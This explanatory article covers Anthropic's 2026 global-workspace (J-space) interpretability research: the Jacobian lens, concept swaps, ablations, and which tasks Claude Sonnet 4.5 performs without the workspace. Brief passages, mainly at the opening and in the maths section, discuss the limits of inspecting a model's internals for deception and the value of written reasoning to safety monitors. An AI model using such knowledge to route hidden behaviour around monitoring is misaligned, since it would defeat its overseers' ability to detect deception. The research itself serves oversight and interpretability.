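# Which tasks language models can do without integrative internal computation, and what this means for safety

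## What it means for a task to use or skip a model's internal workspace

A large language model can continue a Spanish passage without using its internal label "Spanish", but it needs the label to name the language. Researchers at Anthropic showed this by replacing the label with "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when they asked what language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage.

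Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues report the experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026. They argue that a model has a kind of workspace, a small set of internal representations that many of its parts can read, and that some tasks depend on it but many do not. This matters for AI safety because researchers can now read much of the workspace, but checking it for signs of deception reveals nothing about behaviour produced without it.

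Most of the measurements come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer models have overtaken. The team repeated its key results on two models of the same generation, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It is unclear how well the exact figures carry over to current systems.

### How a model processes text

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token position it keeps a vector, an ordered list of several thousand numbers, which at first encodes little more than the token's identity. The model then revises the vector through a fixed sequence of stages called layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. This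 running total is usually called the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes it as a communication channel that all the blocks read from and write to.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from those. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model adds each token it picks to the text and runs again.

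Within a forward pass, each layer can affect only later layers. Layer 20's result, for example, can reach layer 19 only if the model writes out a token and reads it back. A model that answers a two-step question without writing out its working must therefore do both steps in one forward pass and store the first result until the second step uses it. Neel Nanda (2026) points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the natural way to compute (3 + 4) × 2 is to hold a 7 in the residual stream. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, and Anthropic invited the review.

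### Reading activations and intervening on them

Researchers call the values these vectors take during a run "activations" and study them in two ways. The first is to read information from them, for instance with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to answer one question, such as whether the text is in Spanish. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's plain-language summary of the research, compares an unused representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

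The other way is to intervene by changing an activation, letting the forward pass continue, and looking at the output. An ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation. A swap replaces the representation of one concept with that of another and leaves the rest unchanged. If the answer changes in line with the edit, the representation helped produce the original answer.

In the Spanish experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found the label "Spanish" in the activations about as often when the model continued the passage as when it named the language. Reading the activations alone would have suggested that both tasks relied on the label. Only swapping the label showed that the tasks differed in this respect, so any claim that a task skips the workspace has to rest on interventions.

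### Two meanings of "bypass"

People who say that an easy task bypasses a model's deeper processing may have either of two things in mind. One is that the task uses few layers: the answer settles part of the way up, and the later layers add little. Measures of effective depth, which count the layers that contribute materially to an output, test this. The other is that the information behind the answer does not travel through representations that many circuits share. (A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one operation.)

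The number of layers a task needs doesn't determine whether it uses the workspace. In a model with 50 layers, one task might need a small contribution from every layer, each refining a quantity that only the next step of the same circuit can read. Deleting any layer would spoil the answer, but the task skips the workspace, so deleting the shared representations would change nothing. In another task, one circuit might write a concept into the shared format at layer 20 for a different circuit to read at layer 24, with the remaining layers adding almost nothing. This task would depend entirely on the workspace even though it uses few layers.

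There is reason to expect both kinds of route inside one model. Nanda explains that when a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts before the text has shown which of them will matter. Many later circuits could use "basketball", so it is efficient to store the concept along one consistent direction (a fixed pattern across the numbers of the vector) that all of them can read. If only one circuit produces a piece of information and only one other uses it, the two can share a format of their own.

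### Where the idea of a workspace comes from

The word "workspace" comes from neuroscience. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trace global workspace theory to Bernard Baars. In 1988, he proposed that the brain consists largely of specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A global workspace connects them by selecting one piece of information at a time and broadcasting it, so that any processor can act on it. Dehaene and Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, later developed a neuronal version of the theory. The theory predicts that practised routines run without the workspace, but that reporting information or using it in a new way requires the workspace.

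Gurnee and colleagues test this division of labour in language models. The models resemble the brain only in part. They have no clearly separate processors, and they broadcast information in a single pass up the layers, whereas the brain uses self-sustaining loops of activity. The theory is also meant to explain conscious access in people, but the team takes no position on whether models have experiences, and the evidence about tasks doesn't depend on the answer.

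### The Jacobian lens

A model should be able to put the contents of its workspace into words, and Gurnee and colleagues began their search for a workspace with this property. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds the direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary token that makes the model more likely to output that token, either now or later in the text.

The calculation starts with one prompt and a very small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, records how far each number in the final vector moves per unit of change in each number at layer ℓ.

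A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, the model's general disposition to voice a concept and the particular use that this prompt makes of it. Averaging keeps the first and washes out much of the second:

`J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]`

E is an average over positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. For example, suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score of "Spanish" by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in three contexts, and changes the score of "paella" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens links the direction with "Spanish" but not with "paella", whose score rose in only one context.

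To read an activation, one lets the matrix J_ℓ stand in for all the layers that remain and then applies the model's own output step:

`lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )`

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding. The result ranks the whole vocabulary, and its top entries are the words that the activation disposes the model to output. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers give "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token at layer ℓ.

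### From the lens to the J-space

The J-space is the set of activations that combinations of at most k lens vectors can produce, where k is small and no vector has a negative weight. Without these two limits, combinations of lens vectors could reproduce any activation, usually in many ways, because the vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

A two-dimensional example has three lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k = 1. The activation (3, 4) is three times the first vector plus four times the second, but it is also five times the third, so one vector is enough and the activation lies in the J-space. The activation (3, −4) is not a positive multiple of any one vector, so it lies outside the J-space. Its J-space component is (3, 0), the nearest point that a single vector can reach without a negative amount, and the remainder (0, −4) lies outside.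 The real calculation has the same form, but with thousands of dimensions and k usually no higher than 25, and an algorithm called gradient pursuit finds an approximate solution. The J-space consists of certain patterns in the same numbers that carry everything else in the network, so it is not a separate compartment.

### How a swap works

A swap needs the lens vectors of two tokens, say v_s for "Spanish" and v_t for "French", side by side in a matrix V. The first step measures how much of each vector the activation contains. These two amounts are the coordinates c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, a generalised inverse that allows for overlap between the two vectors. The second step exchanges the coordinates, an operation written σ(c), and adds the difference to the activation:

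`h_patched = h + V( σ(c) − c )`

For example, a residual stream might have three numbers, with v_s = (1, 0, 0) for "Spanish", v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "French" and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). Since 3v_s + v_t = (3.6, 0.8, 0), the coordinates are c = (3, 1). Swapping them gives (1, 3), a change of (−2, 2). Multiplying this change by V gives (−0.8, 1.6, 0), and adding that to h gives the patched activation, (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number is still 5 because both vectors are zero there.

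The team used this tool to test whether a representation is shared. They took prompts that asked for different facts about France, such as its capital, language and continent, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit would not have changed all three answers. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the expected new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words.

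### How large the workspace is and where it sits

To estimate how much the J-space holds at once, the team rebuilt activations from lens vectors and counted how many vectors they could add before the next one helped less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in residual stream activations beyond what random directions explain.

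Twenty-five active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Dehaene and colleagues note that several tokens may describe facets of one object or scene, and the list experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support this. As the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared at any one time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly the whole 80-word family appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read, so the J-space probably held the category.

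The J-space component of a model's representations is small but has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into its J-space component, which made up a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped in only the J-space component of a substitute item, that item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, scaled to the same size, had this effect in 5%.

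The workspace also occupies only some of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. Before about layer 38, the lens produces mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, it shows abstract concepts that persist across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token, and the team treats these layers as output machinery rather than part of the workspace.

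All of those signs come from the lens, so the lower boundary could be an artefact of the method. An experiment that did not use the lens makes this less likely. The team blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This change begins at the same depth as the lower boundary found with the lens.

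### Two older lenses

The J-lens refines the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate layer. This is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which assumes that later layers never change how the model encodes a concept. The assumption causes little error near the final layers, but it fails in earlier ones. *J-Space* compares both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" is visible with the J-lens at layer 21, while "spider" becomes visible with the logit lens only after layer 26.

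The tuned lens instead trains a separate translator at each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer without the steps before it. On a question whose unstated middle step was Mars and whose answer was red, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Nanda's explanation is that a trained translator learns everything that usually goes together with an activation, including results that later layers haven't computed yet. The Jacobian measures only the effect of adding a tiny amount of a concept, which is too little to set off that further processing.

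A lens that is good at showing middle steps may be poor at predicting the next token. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens recovered the next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at this on Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues consider that desirable. The GPT-2 result is therefore only weak evidence against the method, though it leaves open whether a model this small has a workspace.

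### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The team's experimental template lens partly solves this by deriving vectors for about 12,700 whole words from passages that lead up to them. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not.

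The lens also returns an unordered list. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are present but not how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and the team does not know whether these are noise or unrecognised content. The team also cannot rule out that the early layers hold concepts in a form the lens cannot detect. The blended-country experiment shows that something changes near layer 38, but it does not show that nothing of the kind exists below that layer.

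These gaps matter most when an intervention has no effect. If a swap does not change the answer, the task may skip the workspace, or the model may hold the concept along a direction that the lens vector only partly matches. Nanda expects such errors to affect interventions more than readings, because ablating an imprecise vector removes only a fraction of the concept. When swaps of number words failed, those words had been only weakly present in the lens before any edit. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the model may compute with small numbers outside the workspace, or may represent them inside it in a form that the vectors for number tokens do not capture. The Spanish result is easier to interpret, because the same edit that did not change the continuation did change the model's answer when it was asked which language it was reading.

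## Continuing a Spanish passage and naming its language

The language experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* keeps the passage and the edit the same and varies only the task. Gurnee and colleagues used eight short prose passages, none of which names the language it is in. With each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to do four kinds of task: continue the passage, say whether it changes language partway through, name the language, or answer a question that depends on the language. The researchers swapped the lens vector of the true language with that of another language at every token of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap from Spanish to French, the answers were:

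| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Does the passage change language? | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

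Across the eight passages, the model's answers changed to match the swap on nearly every trial when it had to name the language or answer questions that depend on the language. The swap had little effect on the other two tasks.

The swap pushes the model towards the word "French", so its effect on the naming task might only be to change one output word. That can't explain Victor Hugo, "Bonjour" or the franc, because the model had to derive each of these from the language.

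The result for the question about a change of language is stranger, since this question also concerns the language of the passage. The Spanish text contained an inserted French sentence. If the model had compared its label for the main text with the language of that sentence, swapping the label to French would have made the two match, and the answer should have become "No". It stayed "Yes", so the model probably notices the change in some other way, perhaps because French words are unlikely to follow Spanish ones.

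### A label that is present but unused

The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four conditions, but the label affected the answers in only two of them. It is unclear why the label appears in the other two. It may be useful to have ready in case it is needed for the next sentence, but Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism by which representations enter the J-space.

The label may still contribute to the continuation, even though swapping it left the continuation unchanged. Spanish text carries many signs of its language in its vocabulary, word endings and word order, and these may outweigh one altered label that normally contributes a little. The swap also changed the label only in the question, so later tokens could still attend to any "Spanish" label in the passage itself. It is safer to conclude only that the continuation doesn't depend on the label at the positions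 where naming the language does.

### A count that appears only on request

A second experiment avoids the problem of position because Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap everywhere in the prompt. They used eleven passages with fixed-width lines, in which a writer has to start a new line before the current one gets too long. Earlier research had found that language models track the number of characters in a line and use it to place the break. The team asked the model to continue the text, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count.

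In one example, the model continued the text and broke the line at about the right column, but no number appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt. Swapping each count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties did not move the break. When asked for the count, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at still more positions, although it never had to output one, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

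The other passages followed the same pattern, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. A perfect exchange would have turned 46 into 66, not 65, but the count in the J-space seems to be approximate. When the team asked the model to count silently, the lens showed "forty" for a 40-character line, but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

The swap did not move the line break, but this is weak evidence by itself because exchanging two amounts that are both close to zero changes almost nothing. The stronger evidence is that the model placed the break correctly while the lens showed no count. The lens may therefore miss information that the model has, and it may also show information, such as "Spanish", that the model is not using.

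The researchers compare line wrapping with blindsight, a condition in which people can guess the location of an object in a damaged part of their visual field better than chance, but report no awareness of seeing it. The comparison is limited because a patient can't become aware of the object when asked about it, whereas the model can bring the count into the J-space when a question requires it. Dehaene and colleagues consider this shift from automatic to accessible information one of the direct parallels with conscious access in people.

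### Predicting a word and naming its grammar

The same shift occurs with grammar and style. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage and asked it either to give the next word, which it could get right only by accounting for some property of the text, or to name that property. The question had to come before the passage because a model can't go back and change how it processed earlier tokens.

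In one passage that called for an adjective, the model continued with "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten entries at any position. When asked for the part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and related labels appeared at three positions. In a passage about past events, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue the passage.

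The team found the same contrast with British and American spelling, formal and informal register, tone, and whether the next clause was singular or plural. The label appeared at few or no positions when the model was asked for the next word, and at several when it was asked to name the property. The predicted words fitted in every case. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

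These are readings without edits, so they show that the label was missing but not what the model used instead. Some independent evidence suggests that information of this kind usually sits outside the J-space. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of simpler features, and checked which features lined up with a few lens vectors. Most did not, and those that lined up least mainly had to do with syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. A probe that did not use the J-space also responded strongly to past-tense sentences when "past" was far down the lens's ranking.

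### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a further test, based on one that psychologists use to separate conscious from unconscious processing. People can produce a word they have been unconsciously prompted to think of, but deliberately avoiding the word is thought to require awareness of it. In the version for language models, a sentence implies a concept without naming it. For example, a sentence describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model has to name either the country implied or a different one.

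Gurnee and colleagues kept the 63 items for which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when it had to name the concept and at most 0.15 when it had to avoid it. They then ablated the concept's lens vector in either the early workspace layers (38 to 54) or the late ones (75 to 92).

Ablation in the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, roughly as expected given how the lens works. Ablation in the early layers left naming almost unchanged, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it.

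Any disturbance might have raised the failure rate, because the team had selected items on which failures were rare. As a control, they perturbed the vector of a different concept in the same category by the same amount. The effect was clearly smaller, so the rise in failures seems to come from losing the concept itself. They propose that the model uses the early representation of France to suppress the word.

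This fits the idea that unusual instructions need the workspace, but it complicates the idea that reporting always needs it. The model could still report France without the early label. Perhaps reporting never required the label at that depth, or perhaps later layers rebuilt the label from information outside the J-space. Ablating one band of layers can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Is the criterion more than a description?

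Gurnee and colleagues infer from these results that a model uses the J-space when it has to hand an intermediate result to an arbitrary operation that the context specifies, and bypasses it when the computation is automatic. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model. Under that definition, the claim that automatic computation bypasses the J-space is true whatever the experiments find.

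The first half of the criterion is testable, because one can often tell from the prompt alone whether it specifies an unusual operation. The best example is the question about the first letter of the character count. Few texts are likely to contain such a question, so the model probably has no dedicated circuit for it. By this criterion, the count should enter the J-space even though the answer contains no number, and it did. The need for the early label when avoiding France fits the criterion for the same reason.

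Other tasks are harder to classify. The prompt also specified the question about a change of language, but the answer did not follow the swapped label. The model may detect such changes automatically and only report the result on request, but we could not have predicted this from the criterion before the swap failed.

The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that seem to run without the J-space, yet swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changed the model's answer about the capital of France. Both findings can hold, because a process that can run without the J-space might still be affected by a false signal placed there. A successful swap therefore shows that the J-space can influence a task, not that the task needs it. It remains unclear whether "the capital of" is an operation that the context specifies or a well-practised association.

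The distance between related words may also matter, though the criterion does not mention it. Dehaene and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment with word sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence beginning with "violin" always ends with "river". Although the association was the same, ablating the J-space impaired the model's predictions when many other words separated the pair, but not when the two were adjacent.

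Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction between flexible and automatic processing seemed clear, and that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. They think a fuller account would need either a criterion for predicting this or a more precise distinction. For now, the distinction is a useful summary with a few successful predictions, and applying it to a new task without running the intervention would be risky.

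Practice might be a better criterion for calling a task automatic, because it doesn't define "automatic" by the result. Anthropic attributes Claude's fluent continuation to practice on an enormous amount of text, and compares it to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. To test the effect of practice, researchers could train a model on a great many examples of the first-letter question and check whether the count disappears from the J-space. The language and line-wrapping experiments compare different tasks in one finished model, so they can't separate the effect of practice from other differences between the tasks.

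### Information in a form the lens does not read

Another possibility is that the automatic tasks use parts of the workspace that the lens misses. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", whatever workspace the model really has. The J-space lacks words longer than one token, and it may have separate directions for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for whether a dog is doing something or having something done to it.

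In the Spanish experiment, the model might have one representation for Spanish as a topic and another for Spanish as the language to write in, and the swap may have changed only the first. Gurnee and colleagues point to a similar split in research by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models store an entity's name or traits in one format while the text is about that entity and in another after the text turns to something else. The models could use the first format to answer explicit questions, but not the second.

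Line wrapping could have a similar explanation. A circuit that places line breaks could track how much room is left instead of how many characters the line has. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties would then not change the quantity the circuit uses. A further difficulty is that the lens shows mostly noise before layer 38. If the model selects Spanish before then, it could carry that choice forward in a form that the swap doesn't change.

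Whether a second format would put these tasks back in the workspace depends on how many circuits can read it. If only the line-breaking circuit can read it, the task still bypasses the workspace, but if many circuits can, the J-space has missed part of the workspace. To find out, researchers would have to identify the direction the automatic task uses, edit it, and see whether other tasks change too.

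The method is unlikely to have failed in general, because the same swaps changed the reported count and the choice of author. So the model must at least treat the information differently when it has to report it or use it in a new way. It is less certain that the model has one workspace that tasks either use or skip. Butlin and his co-authors note that some representations might become accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through separate mechanisms and with little influence on each other.

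### Why "automatic" does not mean "easy"

To decide where to break a line of text, a language model must keep a running count of the line's characters and compare it with the width of the earlier lines. This is awkward because the model receives tokens instead of letters, so it needs some record of how long each token is. Sonnet 4.5 did this without any count appearing in the J-space. When it named the language of a Spanish passage, which seems trivial by comparison, its answer followed the J-space on nearly every trial.

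Opus 4.5 also has difficulty producing the count accurately in the J-space when instructed to. When the team told it to track line width silently, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers in the lens matched the true width, depending on the wording. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the task is hard both to perform and to specify, since some instructions asked for a character count and others, more vaguely, for the column number.

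Human intuition is therefore an unreliable guide to which tasks a model does automatically. People rarely practise counting characters, so they have to do it deliberately. A model trained on large amounts of text with fixed-width lines constantly has to predict where each line will end, but its training data probably contains few questions about how long the lines are.

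## Fourteen tasks with the workspace suppressed

A swap can test only the concept a researcher has thought to replace. To test more broadly which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its strongest contents, whatever they were, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Performance hardly changed on five tasks and fell sharply on seven. The other two tasks used the same maths problems, answered with and without written working, and performance fell much less when the model could write down its steps.

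### How the ablation works

At each token position, and in each layer of a chosen band, the team finds the ten most active lens vectors and removes them from the residual stream. For a single vector v of length 1, this means subtracting the activation's projection onto v:

`h_ablated = h − (h · v) v`

For example, if h = (2, 1, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has no component along v. With ten vectors, the same operation removes everything in the space they span. The forward pass then continues with what is left. The team repeats the removal in every layer of the band, so they can also remove a concept that the model writes back in.

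The team exempts from ablation every token that is among the ten most likely next tokens at that position when the model runs without interference. Lens vectors point towards words the model might say, so without this exemption the ablation could delete an answer just as the model was about to give it. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the exemption should protect "8" at the final position but still allow "spider" to be removed.

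The team suppressed the workspace at three strengths: light, medium and heavy. All three remove ten vectors per position and differ only in the range of layers they cover. Even heavy suppression leaves part of the J-space in place, because it removes only ten of the roughly 25 lens vectors that are typically active. Also, removing a vector that represents a concept imprecisely removes only part of that concept. A model that can still do a task may therefore be using what remains of the J-space. Separately, models can compensate for a missing part, which is a general problem with this kind of experiment.

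### Two-step questions and ordinary text

Gurnee and colleagues first checked that the ablation works as intended, using 50 two-step questions with an unstated middle step. The intact model answers almost all of them correctly. Accuracy fell significantly under ablation and was close to zero under the heavy version.

They then ran the ablated model on documents similar to its pretraining data and counted how often its most likely next token matched the intact model's. At most positions, the ablation affected the prediction much less than it had on the two-step questions. This is plausible because grammar or the last few words often determine the next token in ordinary text.

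In the team's examples of predictions that did change, the intact model had inferred something about the passage as a whole: the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, or whether a text treated an imaging technique as medicine or as physics. The ten removed vectors often corresponded to this information. Without them, the model still predicted a sensible word, but one suited to a more generic text.

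Ordinary text is therefore not entirely automatic, because a few of its tokens depend heavily on the J-space. Most depend on it only a little, so an average over all positions hides the exceptions. This also limits what we can conclude from the finding that the model continues a Spanish passage normally after its language label is swapped. The continuation may not depend on that label, but some of its words may depend on other contents of the J-space.

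### Which tasks survived

Gurnee and colleagues scored performance on each of the fourteen tasks in the table relative to the intact Sonnet 4.5, and used the smaller Haiku 4.5 as a second reference point.

| Task | What the model has to do | Form of the answer | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | One of four options | Almost none |
| Odd-one-out | Find the item that does not belong | An item from the list | Almost none |
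| SQuAD | Answer a question about a passage | Words from the passage | Almost none |
| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | A label | Almost none |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | A label | Almost none |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | A name or short phrase | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step questions | Combine two facts | A word or number | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
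| Analogy | Complete an analogy | A word or short phrase | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text in which every letter is shifted | The decoded text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Free text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarisation | Summarise a text | Free text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnet | Write a sonnet | A poem | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K, direct | Solve a maths word problem silently | A number | Much larger loss than with written steps |
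| GSM8K, written steps | Solve the same problem on the page | Working and a number | Much smaller loss than without them |

Scores on the first five tasks stayed at or near the intact model's level even under heavy ablation. Comparison with Haiku 4.5 shows that the losses on the next seven were large, though the comparison is rough because the gap between Haiku's and Sonnet's scores varies by task.

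Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse a text, classify it and extract parts of it, but can no longer form an abstract picture of the context and generate content that depends on it. Anthropic summarises the results more boldly, saying that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

### Difficulty does not explain the split

The tasks that survived the ablation weren't all easy. MMLU survived, and it includes questions on professional law, medicine and college physics that most people would fail. The ablation badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, which mostly requires the model to recall a fact.

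The TriviaQA result also seems to conflict with the list of automatic tasks. Anthropic lists "recalling simple facts" among the things language models do without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues mention factual recall when describing the tasks that survive suppression, but they also mention recall when describing those that fail.

One possible explanation is that trivia questions often identify a person or place through several clues, which the model has to combine, so some of them resemble two-step questions.

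Another possibility is that the ablation deletes facts before the model needs them. A model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan", but that is rarely the next word, so the exception for likely next tokens wouldn't protect it there. The model would then have to retrieve it again later. In a multiple-choice question, "basketball" would already be one of the options, so the model would only have to recognise it.

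Translation is a problem for the idea that practice makes a task automatic. A large model has seen a lot of translated text, yet the ablation damaged its translations. This may be because translation passes through concepts that several languages share. Even a well-practised task may use the J-space if it needs a common format for many languages. Gurnee and colleagues examined components of the model that respond to a concept in many languages, together with common French words, and then promote the start of the French word for that concept. One component responds to "water" and "água" and promotes "eau". In another test, the model answered in Chinese that the opposite of "small" is "big". When the team swapped the English lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer became "long".

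Sentiment classification survived the ablation, even though stating a text's sentiment is an explicit report and reports are supposed to need the workspace. This may be because the ablation spares the words the model is about to say. The team added this exception to study silent reasoning separately from reporting, so the survival of sentiment classification and CoLA is weak evidence about whether reports need the J-space.

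### Maths problems with and without written steps

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that take several steps to solve. Suppose a shop sells 12 pens in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at $3 each. A model that gives the day's revenue directly has to find 24 and then 36 without writing either number, then multiply by 3 to get 108. When it writes out its steps, it can refer back to the 24 it has written.

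Gurnee and colleagues found that writing out steps made performance on GSM8K substantially more robust to the ablation. They suggest that the model stores intermediate results in the text instead of the workspace. This could work because once "24" is part of the text, it enters the model below the ablated band, and later positions can retrieve it like any other word. Each forward pass then has to complete only a small part of the calculation.

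The exception for likely next tokens probably helps too. When the model is about to write "24", that token is among its most likely outputs, so the ablation doesn't remove it. In the silent version, 24 is an intermediate result that the model is unlikely to output next, so the ablation can remove it.

When the model writes out its steps, it still passes intermediate results from one step to the next, but it does so through text. Its robustness with written steps therefore does not mean that the arithmetic is automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back could count as part of the model's workspace. This use of text also makes written reasoning attractive to safety monitors, because people can read the steps that a model needs to write down.

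Part of the difference may arise because silent problems are harder even for the intact model, and a model that can barely do a task may fail after any disturbance. Written working also gives the model a chance to correct mistakes. If random damage of the same size hurt silent answers just as much, the contrast would provide little evidence about the J-space in particular.

### Answer format as a rival explanation

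The five surviving tasks also let the model choose from a few labels or options, or find its answer in the prompt, whereas the seven that failed require it to produce something the prompt does not contain. The ablation might therefore impair producing an answer more than choosing one, whether or not the task involves reasoning.

Multiple-choice answers tolerate more damage than open answers. Suppose the ablation lowers the score of the right answer by 3 points. If the right option in an MMLU question scored 5 points above the other three before the ablation, the model still picks it. In an open question, the model chooses from its whole vocabulary, so it gets the answer wrong if any other word was within 3 points of the right one. The model could have the same knowledge in both cases and fail only on the open question.

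Errors also accumulate in long answers. If an ablated model has a 5% chance of getting each letter of a coded message wrong, it will decode a 20-letter message correctly only 36% of the time. In a poem or a summary, one odd word can also send the rest of the text in the wrong direction.

Output length alone can't explain the failures. The model failed on two-step questions, analogies and trivia questions, which all have short answers. GSM8K is even stronger evidence, because the version with written steps requires far more text but was more robust than the version without them. If accumulated error were the main cause, performance should have dropped more on the version with written steps.

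The difference between choosing an answer and producing one is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the most similar pairs of tasks differ in this respect. SQuAD and TriviaQA both ask factual questions, but only SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer. Odd-one-out and analogy both depend on relations between words, but only odd-one-out includes the answer in the prompt. The workspace account and the format account therefore predict the same result for both pairs.

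The earlier swap experiments offer some evidence against the format account. In the Spanish experiment, the swap changed a one-word answer but not the long continuation, which we would not expect from format alone. However, swapping one concept is a much smaller intervention than removing ten vectors at every position, so the result may not apply here.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors in layers 38 to 54, about the first third of the workspace, and asked the model to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the stories from 0 to 10 and found only a slight drop in quality. The model can therefore still produce long, free-form writing with some suppression of the J-space. In related experiments on how models describe experiences, the team found that removing more vectors or ablating later layers tended to make responses incoherent. Part of the damage to sonnets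 and summaries may therefore be a general loss of coherence.

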